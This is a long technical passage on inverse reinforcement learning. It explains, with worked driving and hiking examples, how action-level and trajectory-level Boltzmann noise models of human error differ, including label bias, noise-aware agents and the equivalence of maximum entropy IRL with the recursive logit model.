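# Action-level and trajectory-level Boltzmann noise in models of long-horizon human behavior

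## Why a reward learner needs a model of human error, and two places to put the noise

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. The input is a record of behavior, such as the routes a driver took over several months, and a description of the setting, such as a road map. The output is a reward function, which assigns a higher number to a step the more the person wants to take it. This reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward and an algorithm searches for behavior that collects as much of it as possible. Often no programmer can supply the reward. In an example repeated in Rawat and Rust's (2026) survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a cook can show a robot how to scramble an egg, but the reward for the task is hard to write down. Economists have a parallel tradition, dynamic discrete choice,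 that uses much the same mathematics.

In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) explain that a learner might infer a person's reward either to imitate the person or to find out what the person prefers. A wrong reward is acceptable for imitation if it still produces the right behavior, but not for learning preferences. Both uses require an assumption about how preferences turn into actions, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioral model. The learner uses this model to infer the reward from the person's observed actions.

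### One wrong turn

The simplest behavioral model assumes that people act optimally. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the problem of extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". But even a driver who knows a town well occasionally picks a poor route.

In a made-up example, a driver crosses a small town every morning. At the first junction, the driver can choose the main road, which takes 1 unit of time, or a back street, which takes 2. The main road leads to a second junction, where the driver chooses between a bridge that takes 1 more unit and a ring road that takes 3 more. The back street leads into a lane that takes 1 more unit and offers no further choice. The reward for each segment is the negative of its travel time.

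A *state* is a situation in which the driver must decide, here a junction, and an *action* is a road out of it. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions over the whole trip. The *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in the task, which is two here if the lane counts as a decision with a single option. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, which is −2 for the route using the main road and the bridge, −3 for the back street, and −4 for the main road and the ring road.

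The *optimal action value*, Q\*, is the expected return from taking an action now and acting perfectly afterwards. It is −1 − 1 = −2 for the main road, because a perfect driver would then take the bridge, and −3 for the back street. The ring road doesn't affect either value, because a perfect driver never takes it.

In this town a given road always leads to the same place, so the dynamics are *deterministic*. Now suppose that the bridge is a drawbridge that is up one morning in four, and that having to wait lowers the reward for crossing from −1 to −5. The same action now has one of two outcomes by chance, so the dynamics are *stochastic*. The expected reward for crossing becomes 0.75 × (−1) + 0.25 × (−5) = −2. The Q\* of the main road drops to −3, the same as the back street's, so a perfect driver at the first junction no longer has a reason to prefer either.

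In the fixed-bridge example, suppose a learner watches the driver at the first junction on ten mornings. The driver wants only to save time and takes the main road nine times, but once turns into the back street without thinking. A learner that assumes perfect behavior must use that one turn to discard every reward function under which the back street is worse, including the true one. The other nine mornings rule out every reward function under which the back street is better, so the only ones left are those that rate the two routes equally. One of these is zero everywhere, which makes any behavior optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives it as an example of a degenerate answer. The paper also points out that maximum margin planning, a stricter approach, has trouble with imperfect demonstrations. That method looks for a reward that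 makes the demonstrated route better than every alternative by a clear margin, and for an imperfect driver such a reward may not exist.

A driver's choices may also look like lapses because the driver cares about something the learner's map leaves out. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) opens with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the other way. She may be erratic, or have changed her mind, or have just finished an errand that nobody noticed. The paper's simplest model gives her one fixed goal, so it can explain the turn only as noise. In practice, a noise term absorbs whatever the rest of the model omits. The standard interpretation of dynamic discrete choice models in economics attributes the noise to such omissions. Rawat and Rust explain that the person in these models chooses optimally, and the choices look random because the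 observer sees only part of what the person sees.

### Softmax and inverse temperature

The usual remedy is to make better options more probable without making them certain. The softmax rule does this in two steps. It turns each option's value into a weight, exp(beta × value), and then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that the results add up to one. With two options the rule reduces to

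P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × gap)),

where the gap is the difference between their values.

Beta is the *inverse temperature*. At beta = 0, every option is equally likely. For two options one unit apart, like the two roads out of the first junction, the better one is chosen with probability 73.1% at beta = 1 and 99.3% at beta = 5. As beta grows without limit, the rule approaches always choosing the best option, and a learner that uses it approaches the one that cannot account for a single wrong turn.

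Choice probabilities depend only on the product of beta and the gap in value between the options. Two options five units apart at beta = 1 give the same 99.3% chance of choosing the better one as two options one unit apart at beta = 5, so choices alone cannot distinguish a person with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from one with weak preferences who chooses carefully. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) therefore sets the temperature to 1 and measures rewards in the resulting units, which is standard practice in both fields. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that a paper with no beta in its formulas has implicitly set it to 1. Notation also varies, which can cause confusion. Some authors write alpha for beta, some use the temperature, 1/beta,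 and Skalse and Abate call beta itself a temperature parameter although it multiplies the value.

### The two formulas

The softmax rule requires a list of options and a value for each. In a task with several decisions, the two obvious choices for the list are the actions available at the moment, which gives the action-level model, and all the complete courses of action, which gives the trajectory-level model.

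Action-level noise: P(action a in state s) ∝ exp(beta × Q\*(s, a))

Trajectory-level noise: P(trajectory) ∝ exp(beta × return of the trajectory)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". In the first formula, the probabilities sum to one over the actions in a single state, and the person draws a new action at every state. In the second, they sum to one over all trajectories, and the person draws once, for the whole trajectory. A driver who fits the first formula looks for the best way onward at each junction and sometimes turns wrong. A driver who fits the second compares whole routes before leaving home and sometimes chooses a poor one.

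For the small town, at beta = 1, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Route | Return | Action-level noise | Trajectory-level noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, then bridge | −2 | 64.4% | 66.5% |
| Back street | −3 | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Main road, then ring road | −4 | 8.7% | 9.0% |

The action-level probability of the best route is 73.1% for the main road times 88.1% for the bridge, which is two units better than the ring road. The back street has a slightly higher probability in the action-level column than in the trajectory-level column because it is compared only with the best route along the main road, rather than with both routes. This difference is a mild case of what computer scientists call label bias.

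Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, brought the action-level formula into reward learning. They reasoned that an expert trying to collect as much reward as possible looks for the action with the highest Q\* in each state, so a higher Q\* should make an action more likely, and this effect should be stronger when the learner has more trust in the expert's skill. An exponential has both properties and, they add, is easy to work with. They offered no evidence that people err in this way. They called the result a "Boltzmann-type distribution", after the law in physics that gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E / temperature).

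Baker and colleagues reached the same rule from psychology. They showed 16 people animations of a dot moving through a maze toward one of three marked goals, stopped each animation partway, and asked which goal the dot was heading for. Their models assumed that the dot chose each move by a softmax over expected values. The best model, which also allowed the goal to change along the way, closely matched the average judgments with beta = 2. This is evidence about how people interpret the behavior of others, but the experiment did not test whether people themselves choose this way.

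The trajectory-level formula comes from Ziebart and colleagues, who wanted to learn the preferences of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They based it on information theory and made little reference to psychology. Many probability distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average use of highways, side streets and left turns. The principle of maximum entropy selects the one that adds no further preferences, and for deterministic dynamics that distribution is proportional to the exponential of the return. Routes with equal returns therefore get equal probabilities, and the best route is always the most probable, which action-level noise does not guarantee. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues multiplied in the probabilities of those outcomes as an approximation, which makes the modeled driver risk-seeking.

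### From a likelihood to a reward

Either formula gives the probability of the observed behavior for any reward function one cares to propose. Statisticians call this probability the likelihood. Bayes' rule turns it into an inference:

P(reward | behavior) ∝ P(behavior | reward) × P(reward)

The last factor, the prior, is how plausible the reward function was before anyone observed the expert. With action-level noise, the likelihood is a product of softmax terms, one per decision, because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert's way of choosing does not change over time or depend on earlier steps. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) shows that the probabilities of random outcomes can be omitted as separate factors because they are the same for every reward function. They still affect the likelihood through Q\*.

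Suppose the learner uses the ten mornings at the first junction to compare two reward functions, equally plausible at the start: the true one, under which the main road is one unit better, and one that is zero everywhere. The zero reward gives each observed choice a probability of 1/2, and the ten choices together 1/1024, whatever beta is. The true reward gives the ten choices a probability of P⁹ × (1 − P), where P is the softmax probability of the main road. At beta = 1 this is 0.016, so the learner favors the true reward by about 16 to 1. At beta = 5 the ratio falls to about 6 to 1. At beta = 10 the single lapse has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the true reward, and the learner favors the zero reward by more than 21 to 1.

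So a noise model helps only if it allows for roughly as much error as the person makes. (A driver who takes the better road nine times in ten has a beta of about 2.2 on this scale.) Ghosal and colleagues generalize this example by proving that once a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. Their proof covers any list of options, so it applies to whole trajectories as well as single turns.

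### One name for both

Both formulas are in current use, and researchers often call both "Boltzmann rationality". Skalse and Abate use the term for exp(beta Q\*) and count it among the most common behavioral models in the field. Bajgar and colleagues use it in the same sense and list the trajectory-level formula next to it as the maximum entropy approach. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the action-level version the standard Boltzmann rationality model. Robot designers also use the action-level version. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) models people moving near a robot with a softmax over action values, and updates its estimates of beta and each person's goal together as they move.

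Other work applies the same exponential to larger objects. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn a task from a few demonstrations, has one Boltzmann distribution over plans and another over the trajectories that carry out a plan, each with its own beta. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls people Boltzmann-rational when they compare two complete outputs of a language model, so they choose between whole outputs rather than steps within them. A paper's citations do not settle what it means by "Boltzmann-rational" either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites later work by Ziebart for its Boltzmann-rational learner, but that learner chooses one action at a time and comes to value actions by Q\*.

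The action-level and trajectory-level models are easy to conflate. Ghosal and colleagues, for example, write in their introduction that Ramachandran and Amir, Ziebart and colleagues, and Baker's group in an earlier paper arrived simultaneously at the same Boltzmann distribution. In a footnote, though, they decline to follow earlier work in treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, because under stochastic dynamics a person reacts to events and cannot select a trajectory in advance. Their own formula is a third variant. It works action by action, but replaces Q\* with a "soft" value that accounts for later randomness in the person's choices. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a route-learning algorithm that reduces to the action-level model at one setting of its planning horizon and to the trajectory-level model at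 another.

In the small town, the two models' predictions differ by less than three percentage points, so a learner could use either. Whether this holds for real behavior depends on the length of the task and on chance. A trip may have a hundred junctions instead of two, and errors may accumulate at different rates in the two models. A driver can also choose the bridge but not whether it is up. The example also leaves open which model better describes how people drive, play games or plan ahead.

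## Noise on each action: how the per-step model works

Under action-level noise, a learner computes the probability of a demonstration by calculating Q\* for every action in every state, applying the softmax rule within each state, and multiplying the probabilities of the actions the person took. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) use the same method in a psychology experiment in *Showing versus Doing*.

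### From rewards to the probability of a demonstration

Suppose a hiker comes to a fork between a safe road and a mountain ledge. The safe road gives a reward of 9 and offers no further choices. The ledge is 20 steps long and ends in a reward of 10. At each step the hiker can go on or step off, and stepping off ends the trip with a reward of 0. Beta is 0.5.

The standard way to find Q\* is *value iteration*. It starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly updates each one by the rule

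Q(s, a) ← r(s, a) + γ × expected value of max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. If γ is below 1, the values converge to Q\* from any starting guess (Asadi and Littman, 2016, *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*). A task with a fixed end needs no discounting (γ = 1), and a single pass backward from the end gives Q\*. On the last step of the ledge, going on is worth 10 and stepping off is worth 0. The maximum is 10, so going on is also worth 10 at every earlier step back to the fork, where Q\* is 10 for the ledge and 9 for the road.

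The softmax rule then gives the ledge a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 1)), or 62.2%. On the ledge the gap is ten units instead of one, so the hiker goes on with probability 99.3% at each step and completes all twenty steps with probability 87.4%. A demonstration in which the hiker takes the ledge and finishes it therefore has a likelihood of 0.622 × 0.874, or 54.4%.

The first stage is the expensive one, because the learner must find Q\* again for every reward function it considers. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the cost by moving between similar reward functions, for which the best policy usually changes little. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem by working backward. They propose values for Q\* and compute the reward from them:

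r(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ × expected value of max Q\*(s′, a′).

This calculation takes one step. In the small town, the main road has a Q\* of −2 and the best action at the second junction has a Q\* of −1, so the main road's reward is −2 − (−1) = −1. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the same calculation with neural networks, and is the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw pixels.

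### Independent errors and perfect plans

Multiplying the probabilities treats errors at different steps as independent. In this model, a driver who takes a wrong turn is no more likely to take another at the next junction, or to repeat the mistake the next day. Ramachandran and Amir justified this by assuming a fixed way of choosing, but one of the simulated experts they tested their method on planned only a set number of steps ahead, so it would tend to repeat a mistake whenever it returned to the same state. The method still recovered the rewards better than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

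People also repeat mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A learner that assumes independent noise counts each repetition as new evidence. Suppose the driver in the small town wrongly believes that the main road is closed and takes the back street ten mornings in a row. At beta = 1, the learner favors a wrong reward, under which the back street is one unit better, over the true one by about 22,000 to 1.

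Some departures from the best route are deliberate. Ho and colleagues asked people to move through a grid to one of three goals. They told some participants only to reach the goal, and others to show a partner which goal it was. Those told to show the goal took a path that gave it away an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for those told only to reach it. Such a path makes sense only when considered as a whole, so Ho and colleagues model showing as a choice among complete trajectories.

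The other assumption, built into the definition of Q\*, is that every action after the current step will be perfect. The hiker in the model values the ledge at 10 but finishes it only 87.4% of the time, so the ledge is really worth 8.74, which is less than the road. The model still has the hiker choose the ledge on 62% of trips, however many earlier trips ended in a fall. This discrepancy grows with the length of the ledge.

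### Label bias

Softmax compares each action only with the others available in the same state. If the value of every action at a junction rose by 100 units, their probabilities would stay the same. The model therefore compares routes only at the junctions where they split.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the consequence with three equally good routes from A to B. Two share a first turn and separate later, while the third is separate from the start. At the first junction, the driver has two equally good options and takes each with probability 50%. The third route therefore gets 50%, and the two that share a turn get 25% each. Raising beta doesn't change this, because softmax splits ties evenly at any beta.

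The return trip has different odds, even though the routes are the same. If the three routes leave B by separate roads, for example, the driver chooses among all three at once and takes each with probability one third. Ziebart and colleagues call this label bias, a term from research on models that label the items in a sequence. It generally favors routes with fewer branches.

Label bias can also make an inferior route the most probable one. Suppose two routes share a first turn and have returns of −10 and −10.1, while a third, separate route has a return of −10.5. At beta = 1 the driver takes the shared turn with probability 62.2%, because its Q\* is half a unit higher. The driver then picks the better of the two remaining routes only 52.5% of the time, because their returns are nearly equal. The best route therefore has a probability of 32.7%, and the worst has 37.8%. Ziebart and colleagues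 count this against the action-level model, which also predicted taxi drivers' routes less well than their own model did.

But splitting probability in this way is sometimes sensible. If the two routes that share a turn differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver may well think of them as one route. A single softmax doesn't account for such similarities. In an example from *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026), a language model could give eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of one another. Under a single softmax, the ten paraphrases together get about 91% of the probability. They would get 50% if the model first chose what to say and then how to word it. Pitis points to a standard remedy in economics, the nested logit model, which likewise represents a choice as picking a group of similar options first and then an option within it.

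However, the action-level model groups options by where they branch, which may not match how similar they are. The grouping also depends on how the modeler divides the task into steps. If the modeler draws the same roads as one three-way junction, instead of a first junction and a later split, the probabilities change from 50, 25 and 25 percent to a third each.

### A person who expects to make mistakes

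In the *noise-aware model*, a person values actions by what will follow given their own future errors. Two equations define it:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of the sum over a′ of P(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, a′)

P(a | s) ∝ exp(beta × Q(s, a))

The first equation replaces the maximum in value iteration with an average over the person's own noisy choices. The values depend on the choice probabilities, which depend in turn on the values, so a solution is a *fixed point*, a set of values that stays the same when put through both equations. Evans and colleagues use this kind of model even for the agent they call optimal. Economists call its extension to games with several players agent quantal response equilibrium.

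For the ledge, we again work backward from the end. On the last step, continuing is worth 10 and the hiker continues 99.3% of the time, so arriving at that step is worth 9.93. On the step before, continuing is worth 9.93 instead of 10, which makes stepping off slightly more likely, and arriving there is worth 9.86. By the start of the ledge, the value has fallen to 8.16. This is below the road's 9, so the hiker takes the ledge with probability 39.6%, down from 62.2%.

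Expecting errors also makes them more common. At the first step of the ledge, this hiker values going on at 8.29 and steps off 1.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% in the standard model. As a result, the noise-aware hiker finishes the ledge only 81.6% of the time after starting it. The hiker's expected return for the whole task is 8.67, lower than the 8.84 of the standard hiker, who ignores future errors.

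In tasks without a fixed end, this feedback can produce more than one fixed point. A person who expects to do badly later sees less difference between the options now, chooses less carefully, and so does badly. With the same rewards and beta, a person who expects to do well may choose more carefully and do well. Asadi and Littman found an example with two states and two actions that has two fixed points when the discount factor is 0.98 and beta is 16.55. A standard learning algorithm moved back and forth between them without settling. In such a task the reward and beta do not determine the behavior, so a learner that uses the noise-aware model needs another rule to compute a likelihood.

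Averaging over one's own errors also means that an extra option can make a person worse off. A railing that stopped the hiker from stepping off would raise the value of the ledge from 8.16 to 10, even though it would only remove an option that is never worth taking. Pitis, who asks how an agent should choose rather than how people do, requires that more options never lower an agent's value, and adds a bonus for having a choice to ensure this. The average seems more natural as a description of people who know that they make mistakes, since people do put up railings.

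Evans and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent by whether they correctly predict how their own preferences will shift. Both discount delayed rewards so heavily that they may choose a nearby treat over a better meal farther away. The "Naive" agent sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut store and goes in. The "Sophisticated" agent foresees the temptation and takes a longer path. Both agents allow for their own random errors, but the standard action-level model assumes a person who is naive about those too.

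### Slips that ignore the stakes

Both versions of the model make serious errors rarer than minor ones. In the standard version, the hiker passes up the better option 38% of the time at the fork, where Q\* differs by one unit, but only 0.7% of the time on the ledge, where it differs by ten. Yet people can lose their footing or press the wrong key whatever the stakes. The simplest model of such slips has a fixed error rate: the person picks an available action at random with a small probability, epsilon, and otherwise takes the best one. Reinforcement learning researchers call this rule epsilon-greedy and often use it to make an algorithm explore. Ramachandran and Amir excluded experts who explore in this way.

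No single error rate matches softmax at both the fork and the ledge. A hiker who takes the wrong action 0.67% of the time everywhere finishes the ledge as often as the standard hiker, but chooses it at the fork 99.3% of the time. A hiker who errs 38% of the time everywhere matches the standard hiker at the fork, but finishes the ledge about once in 13,000 attempts.

The table compares softmax errors with slips at a fixed rate of 0.67%, for hikers who do and do not expect their own mistakes.

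| Model | Takes the ledge | Finishes it once started | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on Q\* (standard) | 62.2% | 87.4% | 8.84 |
| Softmax, noise-aware | 39.6% | 81.6% | 8.67 |
| Fixed slips, not expected | 99.3% | 87.4% | 8.74 |
| Fixed slips, expected | 0.7% | 87.4% | 9.00 |

When the chance of a slip is fixed, foresight helps, because expecting slips does not cause more of them. The hiker who expects to slip sees that the ledge is worth only 8.74 and almost always takes the road. Fixed slips also remove the problem of several fixed points. An epsilon-greedy person's expected value is a mix of the maximum and the plain average of the available values, and Asadi and Littman note that repeated updates with this mix always converge to a single answer.

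Errors give a learner less information when their rate is fixed than when they follow softmax. If a driver follows softmax with beta = 1 and takes the worse of two roads 27% of the time, the learner can infer that the driver considers it one unit worse. Under a fixed error rate, all inferior actions in a state are equally likely, so the driver's choices show which road is best but not by how much. Pitis also points out that under epsilon-greedy choice, the relative odds of two actions depend on what else is available. If a driver strongly prefers one of two roads and a still better third road opens, the driver will take the original two equally often. Under softmax, the relative odds of those two roads stay the same.

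Zheng, Liu and Ni allow for both kinds of error in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*. Their motivation was taxi data in which most drivers are experienced and honest, but a few don't know the roads or take detours to raise the fare. In their model, every observed action has its own hidden inverse temperature between 0 and 1. Most are close to 1, which gives the usual softmax, but a few are close to 0, which makes those actions almost random however much reward is at stake. The learner alternates between estimating how reliable each action is, given its current estimate of the reward, and improving that estimate while giving little weight to the unreliable actions. The prior allows for occasional extreme values, because under a bell curve a badly wrong action would keep too much influence on the reward estimate.

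A simplified version of their idea reverses the result for the driver who takes the main road on nine mornings out of ten. With beta fixed at 10, the single wrong turn led the learner to favor a reward of zero everywhere over the true reward by more than 21 to 1. If instead 95% of the driver's choices have a beta of 10 and the other 5% are random, the wrong turn has a probability of about 2.5% under the true reward, and the learner favors the true reward by about 20 to 1.

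## Noise on the whole trajectory, and why it can be rewritten as step-by-step choice

Ziebart and colleagues derived the trajectory-level formula, exp(beta × return), by asking what a learner should assume about a driver given only a few averages of the driver's trips.

### The least committed distribution

Suppose a learner knows that a driver's trips across the small town take 2.5 units of time on average, but not which routes the driver takes. The bridge takes 2 units, the back street 3 and the ring road 4. The driver may split the trips evenly between the bridge and the back street, or may take the bridge three times in four and the ring road otherwise. Both patterns average 2.5 units, and so does any mixture of them. Choosing the even split would mean assuming that the driver never uses the ring road, which the average alone does not justify.

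The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty equal to −Σ P log P. Here it gives the bridge 61.6% of trips, the back street 26.8% and the ring road 11.6%. Its entropy is 0.90, compared with 0.69 for the even split and 0.56 for the mix of bridge and ring road. Each extra unit of time multiplies a route's probability by 0.434.

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, show in a few lines why the result is always exponential. The probabilities must sum to one, and the average of each *feature* must match the demonstrations. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as its duration or its number of left turns. Attach a multiplier λ to each constraint, differentiate with respect to the probability of one trajectory, and set the result to zero:

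−log P(trajectory) − 1 + λ₀ + Σ λᵢ × featureᵢ(trajectory) = 0

Solving for P gives

P(trajectory) = exp(Σ λᵢ × featureᵢ(trajectory)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all trajectories. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the exponent is beta times the return, and the multipliers are the reward weights times beta. In the example the multiplier for time is −0.834, so if each unit of time has a reward of −1, beta is 0.834.

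To find the multipliers, Ziebart and colleagues raise the weight of any feature that is more common in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions, lower the others, and repeat until the averages match. For deterministic dynamics, this search can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the global one. Matching the averages is also enough for imitation because, if the reward is linear in the features, the learner gets the same average reward as the demonstrator, whatever the true weights are.

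The principle can be defended without relying on psychology. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a game between a forecaster and an opponent, who may pick any true distribution that fits the known averages. The forecaster's loss is the negative log of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the expected loss against this opponent. This makes it a cautious forecast, but it is not evidence that drivers choose this way. The exponential form also depends on measuring uncertainty by entropy. Dai and Du show that other measures lead to power laws, which can make very poor routes either much more common or impossible.

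### Adding up the trajectories without listing them

The sum Z runs over every trajectory. A town with twenty junctions in a row and three roads from each to the next has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backward from the destination, much as value iteration does. The destination has a weight of 1. The weight of a road is exp(beta × reward) times the weight of the junction it leads to, and the weight of a junction is the sum of the weights of its roads. This takes sixty multiplications for the twenty junctions.

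In the small town at beta = 1, the bridge has a weight of exp(−1) = 0.3679 and the ring road exp(−3) = 0.0498, so the second junction's weight is their sum, 0.4177. The main road has a weight of exp(−1) × 0.4177 = 0.1537, and the back street with its lane has exp(−3) = 0.0498. Adding these gives the first junction a weight of 0.2034, which equals Z, the sum of the weights of the three complete routes.

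A forward pass then computes how often the driver uses each road. At each junction, the driver takes a road with probability equal to its share of the total weight there. About 75.5% of trips take the main road and reach the second junction, and 88.1% of those, or 66.5% of all trips, go on to the bridge. These frequencies give the average features that the learner compares with those of the demonstrations.

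Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) describe the calculation in terms of prefixes and suffixes in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The total weight of all trajectories that use a given road at a given step is the total weight of the ways to reach it, times the weight of the road, times the total weight of the ways to continue. They found that the algorithm Ziebart's group published in 2008 and its 2010 update compute the frequencies only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them. Most public implementations copied the approximation. In their experiments an exact version learned rewards better, so a poor result from older code may be due to the approximation rather than the trajectory-level model.

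### The same distribution, one junction at a time

The shares of weight in the forward pass already amount to a rule for choosing one road at a time. To write the rule in terms of values, take the log of each weight and divide by beta. The result is the *soft value* of a state:

V(s) = (1/beta) × log Σ exp(beta × Q(s, a)), summed over the available actions a

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, and V is zero at the end of the task. The log-sum-exp replaces the maximum in ordinary value iteration. The probability of an action is exp(beta × (Q(s, a) − V(s))), which is a softmax over these Q-values.

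Gleave and Toyer prove that under deterministic dynamics this step-by-step rule reproduces the trajectory-level formula exactly. Multiply the action probabilities along a trajectory and take the log:

log P(trajectory) = beta × Σ [Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)]

= beta × Σ [r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)]

= beta × return − beta × V(s₀)

In the second line, each state after the first contributes its soft value once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the soft value of the starting state, so

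P(trajectory) = exp(beta × return) / exp(beta × V(s₀)),

and Z is exp(beta × V(s₀)). The cancellation works only if the person knows which state comes next, and it fails when outcomes are random. It also requires γ = 1. With discounting, Gleave and Toyer's result holds for a "discounted likelihood", which is not a true probability.

In the small town, the soft value of the second junction is log 0.4177 = −0.873. Under trajectory-level noise, the main road therefore has a Q-value of −1.873, compared with −3 for the back street. The gap is 1.127, so the softmax probability of taking the main road is 75.5%. Under action-level noise, the main road has a Q\* of −2, so the gap is 1 and the probability is 73.1%. The two models agree at the second junction because no choices remain after it. Their predictions for this town differ only because the main road's value is 0.127 higher under trajectory-level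 noise.

A step-by-step version always exists, because the chain rule of probability splits any distribution over sequences into a series of choices of the next item. In *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) derive the equations for soft values from the chain rule when each step is deterministic. They also prove that each set of rewards corresponds to exactly one set of Q-values.

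So a driver who picks a whole route before leaving home and a driver who uses soft values to choose at each junction take any given route with the same probability. A learner that observes only their routes cannot distinguish the two drivers.

### The recursive logit model

Transport economists reached the same equivalence from the opposite direction. They wanted to apply a single softmax, which they call a multinomial logit, to a driver's choice of route, but a real road network has too many routes to list. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (Zimmermann and Frejinger, 2019) describes the usual workaround, which was to generate a set of plausible routes and estimate preferences as if the driver had considered only those. This could bias the estimates.

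Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom (2013), in *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set*, began instead with the choice of the next road. In their recursive logit model, each road has a known utility plus a random term. On reaching a junction, the traveler sees the random terms for the roads that leave it and picks the road with the best total, including the expected value of continuing from there. If the random terms are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, then the expected value of the best option is a log-sum-exp. Fosgerau and colleagues showed that the resulting choices of roads are equivalent to a multinomial logit over infinitely many routes. (The number is infinite because a driver may go around a loop any number of times.)

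Zimmermann and Frejinger point out that the model of Ziebart's group is equivalent to the recursive logit, although the two fields developed them independently. The economists' version has a computational advantage because the backward rule for weights only multiplies by constants and adds. This makes it a system of linear equations, which a computer can solve exactly even when the network contains loops. In their notation, a scale μ divides utility, so beta is 1/μ.

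### Credit for every further continuation

Both models can describe a person who chooses one step at a time by softmax, but they assign different values to the future. Under action-level noise, an action's value is its reward plus the value of the best continuation. Under trajectory-level noise, every other continuation also adds to the action's value, even a poor one. If a state offers n equally good options, its soft value exceeds the value of any one of them by log(n)/beta.

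For the hiker at the fork, the safe road is worth 9, finishing the twenty-step ledge is worth 10, and stepping off is worth 0. Beta is 0.5. The three models in this table differ only in how the hiker values later choices.

| Model | Value of a later choice | Value of the ledge | Takes the ledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-aware | Average over the hiker's own noisy choices | 8.16 | 39.6% |
| Action-level noise | Best option | 10 | 62.2% |
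| Trajectory-level noise | Log-sum-exp of the options | 10.25 | 65.2% |

The trajectory-level value is above 10 because each of the twenty places to step off adds a trajectory with a return of 0. A railing that prevented the hiker from stepping off would lower the ledge's value from 10.25 to 10, whereas in the noise-aware model it would raise the value.

The credit is small here because stepping off is so much worse than going on, but it can be large when a region has many mediocre options. Suppose a driver can cross a district by an expressway in 10 minutes or through a grid of side streets in 12. The grid is four blocks by four, so there are 70 shortest routes through it, and the driver ignores longer ones. The reward is −1 per minute and beta is 1. Under action-level noise, the driver enters the grid on 11.9% of trips, the same share as if the grid had only one route. Under trajectory-level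 noise, each route through the grid is 0.135 times as likely as the expressway, but together they are 9.5 times as likely, so the driver enters the grid on 90.5% of trips. The credit is log 70, or 4.25 minutes, which makes the grid as attractive as a single road that takes 7.75 minutes.

The expressway is still the most likely single route, at 9.5%, while each route through the grid has a probability of 1.3%. A higher beta reduces the credit. At beta = 5, the credit is 0.85 minutes, less than the two minutes the expressway saves, so the driver enters the grid on only 0.3% of trips.

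Loops can make the credit infinite. Suppose three different one-minute loops lead from a junction back to it, again at beta = 1. Each loop multiplies a route's weight by 0.368. Because there are three loops to choose from, the total weight of the routes grows by a factor of 1.10 with each additional lap, and Z grows without limit. Ziebart and colleagues note that this can happen even when every reward is negative. A learner that fits the model to completed trips will avoid such rewards, but a reward written by hand may still make Z infinite.

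### Does the credit describe anything in a person's mind?

The answer depends on what the noise represents. Zimmermann and Frejinger interpret the random terms as factors that the traveler notices and the modeler does not. For example, a delivery truck may be blocking one street this morning, or the traveler may want to stop at a bakery. On this interpretation the credit is a real benefit, because the more routes the grid offers, the more likely one of them suits the traveler today. Economists call this option value, the value of keeping choices open until one knows more.

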